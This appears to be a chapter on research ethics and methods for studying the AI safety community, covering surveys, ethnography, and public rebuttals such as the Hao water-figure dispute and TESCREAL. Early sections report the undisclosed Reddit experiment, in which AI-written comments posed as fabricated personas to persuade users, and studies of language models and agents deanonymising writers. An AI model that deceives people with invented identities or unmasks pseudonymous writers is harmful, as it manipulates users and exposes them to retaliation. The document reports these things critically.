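| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
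|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 17% |
| Models that also had a profile of the poster | 18% |
| Model trained on past winning comments | 9% |
| Human users, for comparison | 3% |

The gap between models and people is large, although more than half of the posts had dropped out and some users may award a delta out of politeness. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, made no detectable difference, since 17% and 18% are well within the margin of error.

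The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The Decoder put the number of comments at 1,783. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so and that telling users would have made the study impossible. They also said that a person had checked every comment for harm.

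The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations the ethics committee made when it reviewed the study. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team gave up both publication and the data, as reported in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

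The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly helped scholars who approached them first. They objected to this team because it had not asked and had manipulated people instead of observing them. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, argues that rules built around individual consent miss this kind of harm to a whole community, and suggests that researchers consult the community first. The experiment also damaged other scholars' evidence. Reddit has removed the AI-written comments, but anyone studying the forum's debates from those months may still find sincere replies that users wrote to the AI's invented personas.

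### How well can language models identify a writer?

Pseudonyms used to give decent protection because unmasking someone took days of skilled work. In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper, well known among rationalists, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words she had never published. In the LessWrong post *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens reports the same result for a self-described very minor internet personality.

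*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models can identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the same Reddit forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with no recent activity there.

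Writers with a lot of text online, including many prominent LessWrong members, are therefore most at risk. Paraphrasing only partly protects them. When another model reworded the texts to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from about 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews. Longer texts were easier to attribute, so a full interview transcript is riskier to publish than a single quoted sentence.

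A newcomer who has published little is harder to recognize by her writing style, but what she says can still identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and had an AI agent try to identify them. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, at $1 to $4 per profile, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they had never tried to hide and were probably easier to find than most.

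Redacted interviews can also be traced to the people who gave them. In December 2025 Anthropic published redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 24 who discussed published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Some participants had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

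*AgentDoxx* (2026) tested 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. With names and similar details masked, at least one model identified the person in 85.3% of a sample. That rate is probably close to a worst case, because everyone in the test had a public record to find.

Even a low risk per person adds up across a study. Li identified just under 5% of the 125 scientists. If each of 20 interviewees independently has a 5% chance of being identified, the chance that at least one is identified is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A consent form with the line "nobody will be able to identify you" would then probably be false for at least one of them. A social scientist can honestly promise to leave out names, keep transcripts private and show people their quotations before publication. She should add that a colleague, or a model released after the study appears, may still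 identify them.

### One comment by a junior employee

Suppose a pseudonymous user posts this comment in October: "I joined the evals team in March, straight from a physics PhD. We get nine days with a model before launch. I've never seen our results delay one." ("Evals" are tests of what a model can do, including dangerous things.) A social scientist wants to use it in an article about safety work at AI companies.

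| Treatment | What the article prints | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | The full comment, with the pseudonym and a link | The wording, the date and the replies |
| Consent | Whatever wording and attribution she approves | The same, if she agrees to a link |
| Paraphrase | A new employee at an AI company wrote that safety testers had little time before launches and that she had not known their results to delay one. | Nothing, unless a colleague compares it with the original |
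| Composite | "Maya", a tester with doubts about her job, built from three people's comments | Nothing |

Naming her is the wrong choice here. Her manager could recognise her from the start date and the physics degree alone, and the nine days may be confidential under her contract. A reader might also take the composite, "Maya", as evidence about how one company works, when the details came from three.

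The social scientist should write to the commenter privately through the forum, never at work, and explain that colleagues might recognise her even in a paraphrase. If she agrees to an exact quotation, the social scientist should still consider whether the article needs one, since she may underestimate what her employer could do. If she doesn't answer, the paraphrase is defensible, but her "never" is weak evidence because she had been at the company for only seven months and may have seen only two or three launches. Giving her start date would make this clear to readers, but it would also help her manager identify her. Writing "in her first year" gives readers most of what they need and fits more people. If she refuses, the social scientist should leave the comment out and look for the same information in a company document or from someone senior enough to speak openly.

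## How do you study people who already analyse themselves?

AI safety researchers often explain one another's behaviour as a sociologist might, saying that a colleague took a job for its status, that funders reward the wrong work, or that people worry about a danger because their friends do. A social scientist who reaches one of these conclusions after two years of fieldwork may find that a member posted it on LessWrong long before. She then has to treat the post both as evidence of how members think and as a rival explanation that may be better than hers.

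### Interpreting people who interpret themselves

Giddens (1984), in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, called a general form of this problem the double hermeneutic ("hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation). Unlike the particles physicists study, the people sociologists study already have an interpretation of what they are doing. A sociologist first has to learn what people in a setting must know to get by there. On LessWrong, for example, she has to learn that "updating" means changing one's mind in response to evidence. She then describes the setting with her own concepts, which Giddens calls second-order because they build on the members' concepts. The members may start using her concepts in everyday life, and those concepts then become first-order.

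Giddens concluded that people can learn about any social mechanism that analysts identify, and take it into account when they act. A sociologist's finding may be new only to outsiders, and members who object to it may have good reasons. But Giddens also thought that people overlook some of the conditions they act under and some of the consequences of their actions. A grant-maker can explain why she funded each of 50 projects and still not know that applicants have begun to copy her vocabulary. Outside research is most useful in cases like this.

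According to Giddens, people usually put their reasons into words only when asked, typically because they have done something puzzling. Many AI safety researchers publish their reasons for career moves and donations unprompted. This gives social scientists plenty of material, but it comes from people practised at presenting their reasons.

In *Making Up People* (2006), an essay for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how classifying people changes them, which he calls the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Unhappy people developed the symptoms their psychiatrists expected, at first two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out still more personalities. By then the patients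 were no longer the kind of people the diagnosis had first described.

Hacking's account involves a classification, the people it applies to, and experts who work through institutions to produce and teach knowledge about those people. With multiple personality, the patients and the experts were mostly different people. AI safety researchers write the surveys about their community, answer them, and run the organisations that act on the results, so a loop can form without any outsider.

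Suppose a sociologist reports that AI safety organisations favour applicants who use rationalist jargon. Applicants read her article and learn the jargon, so employers stop paying attention to it. Five years later another sociologist finds no connection between jargon and hiring, and both may be right. To show that the article caused the change, the second sociologist would need application records from before and after its publication, and some evidence that employers had read it. Otherwise a change of fashion would explain the result just as well.

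### Experts who do the ethnographer's work

*Refunctioning Ethnography* (Holmes and Marcus 2005) uses the term para-ethnography for analysis by expert subjects that resembles the ethnographer's own. Such experts notice exceptions and contradictions that their formal methods leave out, and often express them as anecdotes or hunches. Holmes and Marcus developed the idea from Holmes's interview in the early 1990s with Jean-Marie Le Pen, leader of the French far-right National Front. Holmes expected an insider's account of nationalist politics, but Le Pen gave him a theory of Europe. Le Pen argued that European integration looked like an economic project but was creating a multiracial and multicultural society, and that nobody was saying so. He used anecdotes to tell a larger story about European society, much as an anthropologist might. Holmes and Marcus then used his account as a starting point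 for their own study of integration.

Le Pen opposed the change he described, and his analysis served his campaign against it. Members of the AI safety community also have stakes in their analyses, though usually milder ones. A theorist who says funders prefer research with quick, measurable results may be correct, and she would also benefit if funders believed her.

Holmes and Marcus want ethnographers to treat expert subjects as partners in research. By 2008 they were calling for "deferral to subjects' modes of knowing", a phrase quoted in *Lost in translation?*, an article on collaborative research in medical trials. *Trouble in para-sites* (Gilbert 2015) describes an attempt to set up such a partnership in London's mining finance market. The experience troubled Gilbert, who went on to look for more critical ways of studying expert elites. Deferring to members of the AI safety community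 makes more sense for learning what they mean by a word than for explaining why the community behaves as it does, because members disagree about the explanation and the social scientist would have to choose whom to defer to.

### A member asks for an ethnographer

By May 2019 a member had posted *I want an ethnography of EA* on the EA Forum. The member argued that debate could not settle many of the movement's disagreements because they came down to values or to how realistic a catastrophe felt, and that work on the long-term future produced few short-term predictions that might expose bias. The member wanted an outsider to describe what each belief did for the group without getting bogged down in its content, and thought the most interesting beliefs would be those with "the greatest reason to persist without being true".

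An ethnographer can find out what a belief does for a group, but this won't show whether the belief is true. The belief that AI may soon become dangerous brings recruits and donations to safety organisations, and would do so whether or not it were true. To show that a belief survives for social reasons, she would need to see it outlast good evidence against it, or see people drop it after leaving the group even though they had learned nothing new about AI. She would have to understand the arguments to recognise either of these, so she could not ignore the content of the belief.

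One writer wanted an ethnographer to find things that members of the effective altruism movement were "too embedded in to see". An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, replied that members should write more about why they donate where they do. The employee guessed that over 90% of the members of Giving What We Can, a group of people who pledge to give away part of their income, had no distinctive reasoning of their own. Another commenter objected that people write up the decisions that are easy to justify or that make them look good, so more such posts might make the overall picture less accurate. This selection bias affects any study that takes members' published reasons at face value.

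Commenters also pointed to two existing theses, by Nick Philips (2015) and Dan Artus (2018). A version of Artus's work on London effective altruists, with most of the unrelated material removed, soon appeared on the forum. One commenter doubted that people, especially prominent ones, would want a stranger to expose their blind spots. The author thought effective altruists were "at least ostensibly" very open to study. But it is easy to welcome an ethnographer in principle in a movement that values self-criticism, so letting her watch a grant decision would be better evidence of openness. Someone else offered to pay for the project, which would have made the ethnographer financially dependent on the people she was studying.

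### Ana Lopez asks LessWrong for help

Ana Lopez, a sociology student at the University of Buenos Aires, got methodological advice from a member of the community before she had collected any answers. In *Ana Lopez's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, she asked members how they became involved in AI safety. She also explained her theory that people who want action on a problem use narrative strategies to present it as everybody's concern.

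One commenter correctly warned that asking on LessWrong would miss people who stayed away because they disagreed with the local consensus, and that explaining the theory before asking the questions might influence the answers. The commenter suggested more structured questions: what respondents do about AI safety, how worried they are on a scale from 0 to 10, and how and when they first heard of it and got involved. The commenter also asked what Lopez was comparing the network of organisations with when she called it "very large", saying that global warming probably gets 1,000 times as much attention and money.

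The new questions would have been easier to answer, and the answers easier to compare, but the change would have altered the study. Lopez had asked for stories, in which people decide for themselves what matters. One person might begin with a book, another with a failed application to a doctoral programme and a friend who knew of a vacancy. A score of 8 for worry would leave out these details. If a social scientist accepts every improvement members suggest, she may measure only what they consider important. Lopez could have kept her open request and put the structured questions after it.

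The commenter also tried to put the theory in plain words, saying that people who see a problem try to convince others that they have it too. The commenter then asked whether this implied that the problem was false and the people were lying. The theory doesn't imply either. Joseph Gusfield, one of the sociologists Lopez relied on, wrote about drink-driving in America. The deaths were real, but campaigners still had to persuade the public to blame drinkers rather than unsafe cars or a lack of buses. However, the word "strategy" does suggest calculation, and other readers may have heard the same accusation and not replied. Lopez could have avoided this by collecting the stories first and explaining her theory afterwards, with an example like Gusfield's.

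The reply is also evidence about the community, since it shows a member responding to sociology with numbers and definitions. But it comes from one person, who reported being "kinda worried" about AI safety but not doing anything about it.

### When a finding becomes a rule

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes eight rules for the field and presents some of them as remedies for what Ahmed and colleagues found in their 2024 study of the community. Ahmed and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, so Navaie would require researchers to release their code and data and to submit major safety claims to adversarial testing by an independent team. Ahmed and colleagues also noted that a small group had a great deal of influence on policy, and Navaie would require such groups to document their claims more fully.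 Members already share ideas on forums, and Navaie would build on this habit by requiring them to share research materials.

Here, researchers' second-order concepts are becoming first-order concepts that community members use themselves. Describing the field as reliant on trust supports a rule against relying on it only if trust makes the field's conclusions worse. It may well do so, but people who know one another's work may also spot mistakes faster, and the description doesn't show which effect is larger.

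If journals adopted the code, the evidence available to later researchers would change as well. Researchers would publish more documentation, and an ethnographer might conclude that reputation no longer mattered much, although readers might still use it to decide whose documentation to open. Navaie expects some people to comply in form only and suggests random checks. Measurements from before any journal adopts the code would help later researchers judge its effect, and Navaie has begun to collect some. In a pilot sample of 10 alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim, but with so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. The code is still a proposal, so its effect on how the community works is unknown.

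### Members surveying members

AE Studio, an organisation with its own interest in alignment research, measured how well members know their community. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, asking what they believed and then what they thought their community believed.

| Topic | What respondents thought their community believed | What respondents themselves believed |
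|---|---|---|
| Which alignment research directions are promising | Close to the actual ranking | Evaluations and work on models' inner workings came top |
| Artificial general intelligence within five years | Alignment researchers generally expect it | They generally did not |
| Alignment work and making AI more capable | Alignment researchers see the two as incompatible | They generally did not |
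| Causes concerned with the long-term future as effective altruism's main focus | More than 40% would agree | About 25% agreed |

Effective altruists also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their community valued high intelligence. An ethnographer who asked these people what "everyone" in the community thinks would have got several wrong answers, and her informants' agreement would have made those answers look reliable. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports a related problem. Many people its organisers had spoken to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood.

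Some of the errors may come from AE Studio's sample. Its survey of effective altruists excluded people who do technical alignment work, but asked respondents to predict the views of the whole movement. On a five-point scale, they predicted an average rating of 4.43 for work on AI and other existential risks, while their own ratings averaged 3.84. Even if everyone excluded had given a 5, they would have to make up about half of the movement to close the gap (3.84 + 0.51 × 1.16 ≈ 4.43), so the exclusion can explain only part of it. Respondents who volunteered after seeing a forum post may also differ from other members. In the comments on *Key takeaways*, readers disputed whether the most committed effective altruists were lukewarm about the long-term future, and AE Studio replied that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged.

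AE Studio asked people to rate research directions taken from an existing review, so the ratings cover only approaches the review had listed. AE Studio itself favours neglected approaches and interpreted several results as supporting them. But it published the anonymised data, so outsiders with different interests can use the data to investigate their own questions.

Members criticised another survey much as academic reviewers would. *Survey of AI safety leaders* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Of these, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended memos promoting this priority, polled the attendees, and presented the result as agreement among leaders. The survey's author replied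 that, for most of the time, attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any memos.

The same commenter found the question about resources ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more money for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another. The survey would have needed a different question to tell these two groups apart. It also left out questions an outsider might have asked, such as who at the summit could direct funding and whose advice they took.

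### What people say, what they do and how they explain it

*The Seeker's Game* (2023) is a collection of short anonymous stories based on a visitor's interviews with people in Berkeley's effective altruist community, most of them involved in alignment. "Adrian" develops ideas by free association. Before posting on LessWrong, he restructures the text and adds citations and arguments because he thinks readers might otherwise dismiss it. A researcher can therefore learn little from the finished post about how he reached his conclusion. "Richard" says that when he asks people about their life decisions, they give arguments on the merits and seem to play down social reasons.

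Richard's remark is a theory about other people, and a social scientist should test it. Suppose a researcher leaves one branch of AI safety for another and says the new work will do more to prevent a disaster. Her messages show that two friends had moved a month earlier and that she accepted the job before reading any of the papers she now cites. A former colleague says she moved for status. The social scientist should record the stated reason, the sequence of events and the colleague's explanation separately, because each could be wrong for a different reason. The dates rule out reading the papers as the cause, but her friends may have already told her the papers' arguments.

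The explanations also make different predictions. If researchers move to a new branch for status, they should follow prestige even when their opinion of the work has not changed. If arguments persuade them to move, people with no friends in the new branch should also join it once they have heard the case for it. Interviewers could look for both patterns by talking to 30 researchers every few months for two years. A single interview after the move would capture only the explanation the researcher had settled on.

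Rehearsal also affects the probabilities people report. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum member recalled feeling uneasy about answering a 2020 survey honestly, because honest probabilities might make the community seem weird. The member gave them anyway, but had noticed giving uncharacteristically low figures in conversation. A social scientist could measure this effect by asking the same people for estimates anonymously and then in front of colleagues.

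*The Seeker's Game* let participants correct drafts and reported whether each still endorsed the account months later. In 2023, "Aaron" said that the movement's programme for building local groups might do more harm than good, but he later withdrew his endorsement of the account. He may have changed his mind or regretted being so frank. Printing both lets readers see what he said at the time without mistaking it for his later view.

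### Does self-analysis make the work easier?

Studying people who already analyse themselves saves time at the start. Members supply hypotheses, explain the jargon and point out bad samples, often within days and for free. But they also supply finished explanations, which are tempting to adopt because they already sound like sociology. Some members think the community analyses itself too much. A handful of respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed with the project's aim because they thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact.

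The AE Studio results suggest that constant discussion doesn't reliably produce self-knowledge. Alignment researchers predicted their colleagues' views on research directions well but their views on timelines badly, even though they argue about both in public. One possible reason is that people who expect powerful AI soon write about it more often than people who don't, so readers overestimate how common that view is.

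A social scientist could test how well members of the AI safety community understand it by asking them to predict her findings before she publishes them. Correct predictions would confirm that their own analysis was adequate on that point. If most of them are confident and wrong, she has found something their analysis missed. She could then repeat the test with a group that spends less time on self-analysis, such as the staff of a university chemistry department. If the chemists predicted findings about themselves just as well, she would have no reason to give AI safety researchers' explanations of their own community more weight than chemists' explanations of theirs.

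## What does a public rebuttal from the people studied show?

Members of the AI safety community often publish rebuttals to studies about them within days, in a forum post or a Twitter thread. A long, confident rebuttal can make a study look discredited even when the study is right. How much a rebuttal counts against a study depends on what it disputes.

If a study found that a foundation gives most of its AI safety grants to people its staff already know, members of the community could reply in four ways.

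| Kind of reply | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a checkable fact | "Staff knew 12 of the 40 grant holders, not 28." | The list of grants, and evidence of who knew whom |
| Dispute over interpretation | "The field is small, so staff know all the good people." | Whether strangers got fewer grants for proposals that outside judges thought equally good |
| Rejection of the category | "'People they know' covers both close friends and people they met once at a conference." | Whether the finding holds for each group separately |
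| Attack on motive | "The author applied for a grant and didn't get one." | Application records, though they wouldn't show whether the finding is true |

Most rebuttals mix different kinds of claims. A reader who judges a rebuttal as a whole may find an unsupported claim about someone's character more credible because a claim about a number is correct.

### How far should a rebuttal move a reader?

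A community that argues as much as this one will rebut many sound studies. Suppose 30% of outside studies have a serious flaw, and members publicly rebut 90% of the flawed studies and 80% of the sound ones. Suppose also that independent checkers confirm a factual error in 60% of the flawed studies and 10% of the sound ones, since sound studies contain mistakes too. These hypothetical rates give the following results for 1,000 studies.

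| What a reader learns | Flawed studies | Sound studies | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Members rebutted the study | 270 | 560 | 33% |
| Nobody rebutted it | 30 | 140 | 18% |
| A checker confirmed an error | 180 | 70 | 72% |

A public rebuttal is weak evidence that a study is wrong, because members of the community would probably have written one even if the study were right. A confirmed error is much stronger evidence, and it is conclusive if it is in the study's central claim.

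A rebuttal is also worth more when it comes from someone who seldom writes them. If a member has praised five critical studies and objects to the sixth, her objection is better evidence than the same words from someone who objected to all six. A social scientist can look up a member's past responses in the forum archives.

### A thousand times too much water

In *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI and the AI industry, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Masley, the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged this claim in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. He calculated that the book's figure for the residents' consumption came to 0.2 litres per person per day, at most a tenth of what an adult needs to drink, and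 guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres.

Hao (2025) investigated with a Chilean collaborator and found that Masley was right, because a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Google's environmental report gave the data centre's possible use as 169 litres per second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The government document put residential use in 2019 at 5,097,946 "litres", which produced a ratio of 1,045. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the true ratio is 1.045. Hao took responsibility, thanked Masley, and sent her publisher a new sentence saying that the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

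Anyone can repeat this division and get 0.2 litres of water per person a day, which is too little to live on. That result doesn't depend on who found the mistake or who paid them. Undark (2025), in an article first published by WIRED, reported that an AI industry group had approvingly shared one of Masley's posts, and that he has written an exhaustive disclaimer denying that the industry pays him.

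However, Masley accused Hao of exaggerating by a factor of 4,500, because he combined the unit error with a second complaint, that 169 litres per second was the most Google could draw. He expected normal use to be far lower. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same amount and used around 20% of it. Hao kept the maximum and replied that researchers don't agree on what discount to apply, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it requested a 48% increase for three data centres.

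Meter readings would settle this, but there won't be any, because Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer. The next best evidence would be metered use at many data centres as a share of their permits. One site in Oregon isn't enough to estimate how far use usually falls below the permitted maximum, though it does suggest that the maximum is well above normal use. Hao's "could use" is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know that the figure is a maximum will probably take it as a forecast.

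Rebuttals need checking too. In a post about someone else's arithmetic, Masley estimated the data centre's normal use by converting 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion litres a year. The correct figure is 1.387 billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, since the data centre's share of the local water system falls only from 3.3% to 2.6%, and he had rounded it to 3%.

Masley also caught a misused word in Hao's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she relied on gave this as the amount withdrawn, most of which returns to its source, and estimated consumption at about 9% of that amount. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that some of the water goes to generating electricity.

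Neither correction addressed Masley's objection to the chapter's main theme, which presents data centres in South America as a continuation of colonialism. He thinks they may just be a trade in which a country gives up some water and gains an industry it can tax. Evidence about who negotiated the terms, who received the taxes and whether residents lost any water would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because people also differ over what makes a trade fair. When Hao published her corrections, Masley commended her and said he still had some background disagreements.

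Readers have good reason to recheck the book's other calculations. The unit error gives them much less reason to doubt Hao's interviews, since someone can misread a table and still report a conversation accurately. The book had nearly 1,000 Amazon reviews when Masley wrote, and he believed he was the first person to notice the mistake, so months without a rebuttal had been poor evidence that the number was right.

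### When the proof is in someone's inbox

Some facts are harder for outsiders to check. The philosopher Émile Torres used to support longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, but now attacks it. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Torres said that MacAskill had thanked five climate experts whom nobody had consulted. John Halstead, who had worked on the book's climate research, replied in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that four of the five had given advice. He said the fifth had been too busy and was credited by mistake.

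The Bulletin asked MacAskill's side about the claim before publication and received a denial. It printed the claim anyway, with an editor's note, and later refused to correct it because the note provided balance. That is reasonable for a dispute over interpretation, but the editors could have settled this one by checking the correspondence with the five experts, and Halstead offered to provide evidence. Even on Halstead's account, Torres had found one real mistake among the roughly 106 experts the team consulted.

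The letter in turn accused Torres of sending misleading emails to the people thanked in the book and making some of them uncomfortable. Eschment, a forum member who agreed that the Bulletin owed an apology, noticed that the Twitter thread offered as evidence did not report any discomfort caused by Torres. Her comment is more informative than simple praise for the letter because she checked her own side's evidence.

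### Does "TESCREAL" describe anyone?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru started the community's best-known dispute over a category. They were writing a paper on why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article by Torres, explains that they coined the acronym TESCREAL to avoid repeatedly listing seven long words: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to take people far beyond their current abilities. Extropians and cosmists hope that such "posthumans" will spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, presents the finished paper,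 whose subtitle links the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders see such shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

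Torres denies having claimed this. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a post on LessWrong, Torres counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they want to create a posthuman species, which excludes some effective altruists. Torres compares the seven ideologies to places on a wall map, which look distinct up close but merge from across the room.

How broadly to group these movements depends on the question. Torres shows that their founders hired one another, shared offices and organised events together, including one that helped DeepMind get its first funding. A historian of the AI companies can use the broad category to study those connections, and can check each one in archives. A study of what AI safety researchers believe today needs narrower categories, since people often join a movement without adopting its founders' hopes. Someone studying AI policy needs even narrower ones, since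 Yudkowsky and a leading advocate of faster AI development would vote on opposite sides of a ban, even though Torres finds only one significant difference between them. They disagree about whether AI must share human values before anyone builds a superintelligent version.

A survey could test the category by asking AI safety researchers and other computer scientists about each belief separately, without using the acronym. If researchers who worry about human extinction are much more likely than their colleagues to want posthumans, the grouping describes something about them; otherwise, it mainly describes the earlier thinkers who influenced them.

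Torres also asserts that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A LessWrong commenter guessed that the share is 5–10% of adults there and under 20% of employees at technology companies. Nobody in the exchange had data. Torres supports the claim by describing an imaginary party whose guests all stand for real people, but most of those people are prominent, so the example can't show what ordinary programmers think. Torres adds that many transhumanists don't use the word, so a survey would have to describe the belief and ask whether people share it.

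In *The Seeker's Game*, the collection of anonymous stories from Berkeley's effective altruist community, "William" reports that people there seem to agree on a transhumanist future. He rejects it himself but keeps fairly quiet, partly because he fears starting a culture war. His story supports Torres on what people say in Berkeley and Brennan on what an individual may believe. It also suggests that more people disagree than say so.

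Members' dislike of the label is weak evidence against it. People can be wrong about which group they belong to, and Torres admits that the word is partly a term of abuse, which would be reason enough to refuse it. (Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, a small example of a looping effect.) But the insult does harm the research, because a social scientist who asks people whether they are TESCREALists will learn who minds the insult, and they may refuse to be interviewed again.

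### Motives and harassment

Each side also explains the other's views by motive. Brennan concludes that Torres is critical because Torres completely rejects technological progress. Torres thinks people in Silicon Valley avoid the acronym partly because they consider its inventors "woke". Neither explanation, even if correct, would change how well the category fits AI safety researchers.

The economist Glen Weyl once attacked the rationalist community and later explained why that was wrong. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, he writes that he saw Silicon Valley as the world's greatest unaccountable concentration of power. He also admits that he singled out the rationalists, though he usually tries to work with communities he disagrees with. An admission like this is better evidence of motive than an opponent's guess. It gives readers a reason to reread Weyl's earlier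 criticism, but they still have to check each claim, because he could have singled out the rationalists unfairly and still described them correctly.

Torres makes a more serious charge in *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*, which accuses the effective altruist community of targeting critics with lies, harassment and threats. The piece responds to a pseudonymous article that made personal accusations against Torres, who denies them. The messages, with evidence of who sent them, could show whether individuals threatened Torres. Attributing the threats to the community would require further evidence, such as proof that its leaders encouraged them or that its critics receive more threats than critics of other online groups of similar size.

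Brennan condemns the threats and argues that if one person in 10,000 thinks death threats are acceptable, critics will receive some even though the other 9,999 are appalled. A forum with 200,000 readers would have 20 such people, enough to make a critic's life miserable. The argument is a sound warning against blaming everyone, but it doesn't establish that such people are no more common in this community than elsewhere.

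Neither threats against a critic nor the critic's own bad behaviour shows whether their argument is correct. But harassment can distort the evidence that later scholars find. If some people keep their criticism to themselves because they fear abuse, or fear losing mentors and collaborators as *Democratising Risk* describes, the published record will be more favourable to the community than its members' opinions are.

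### Sorting a long reply

A LessWrong member posted an article by other people about rationalism and democracy in Silicon Valley. It suggested that rationalist ideas lead towards those of the neo-reactionaries, who would replace democracy with something like a monarch or a chief executive. The article seemed to assume that democracy depends on everyone being about equally rational, so people who think most of us reason badly should oppose it. In a very long reply, one commenter argued that bad reasoning is instead a reason to support democracy, because democracy limits the damage that one foolish person can do. If everyone were wise and kind, the commenter said, a country could pick its ruler at random.

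This reply is a strong argument against the claim that rationalism logically leads away from democracy. It doesn't show how many rationalists have doubts about democracy, and measuring that would take an anonymous survey. Another member disputed the article's factual claim that the neo-reactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin played a significant role in LessWrong's early days. Someone could probably settle that in an afternoon by searching the forum's archive.

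The member who had posted the article then separated its mistakes from its core criticism, which is unusual in such arguments. This member agreed that democracy is only one way to combine people's preferences, that the article made vaguely insulting associations, and that Yarvin had not been a key figure. But the member took its core criticism to be that rationalists turn social questions into optimisation problems and judge ideas on too few dimensions, so they miss what outsiders are trying to tell them. The long reply's point that rationalists constantly warn about the dangers of optimisation doesn't answer this criticism, because a person who warns against optimising the wrong thing is still thinking in terms of optimisation.

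A social scientist could test the surviving criticism by giving rationalists a complaint written by an outsider, such as a teacher worried about social media, and asking them to restate it. The outsider would then judge whether they had understood the complaint. Lawyers or nurses could do the same exercise for comparison.

Public argument improved the rebuttal as well. Other members objected to the long reply, and its author withdrew two points after noticing that they attacked different versions of the same claim. Anyone who quotes a forum rebuttal should therefore read the whole thread. Another commenter had dismissed the article largely because it said "rationalism" where members say "rationality". The wrong word suggests that a writer has spent little time with the group, but it is not an error in the argument.

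### What silence means

Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that several overlapping groups had merged into one AI safety community with clearly defined shared values. Members had reason to dispute this, but when someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few comments were about readability. One reader found the blocks of text too long and could not find the main point. The poster explained that it was someone else's paper, and the reader suggested that the site format abstracts better.

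The thread is decent evidence that the paper failed to get its main claim across to one reader, but almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. It also doesn't show that LessWrong accepted the findings. In the hypothetical table, silence cut the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 18% only on the assumption that members notice flaws and say so, which people who read only the abstract don't do.

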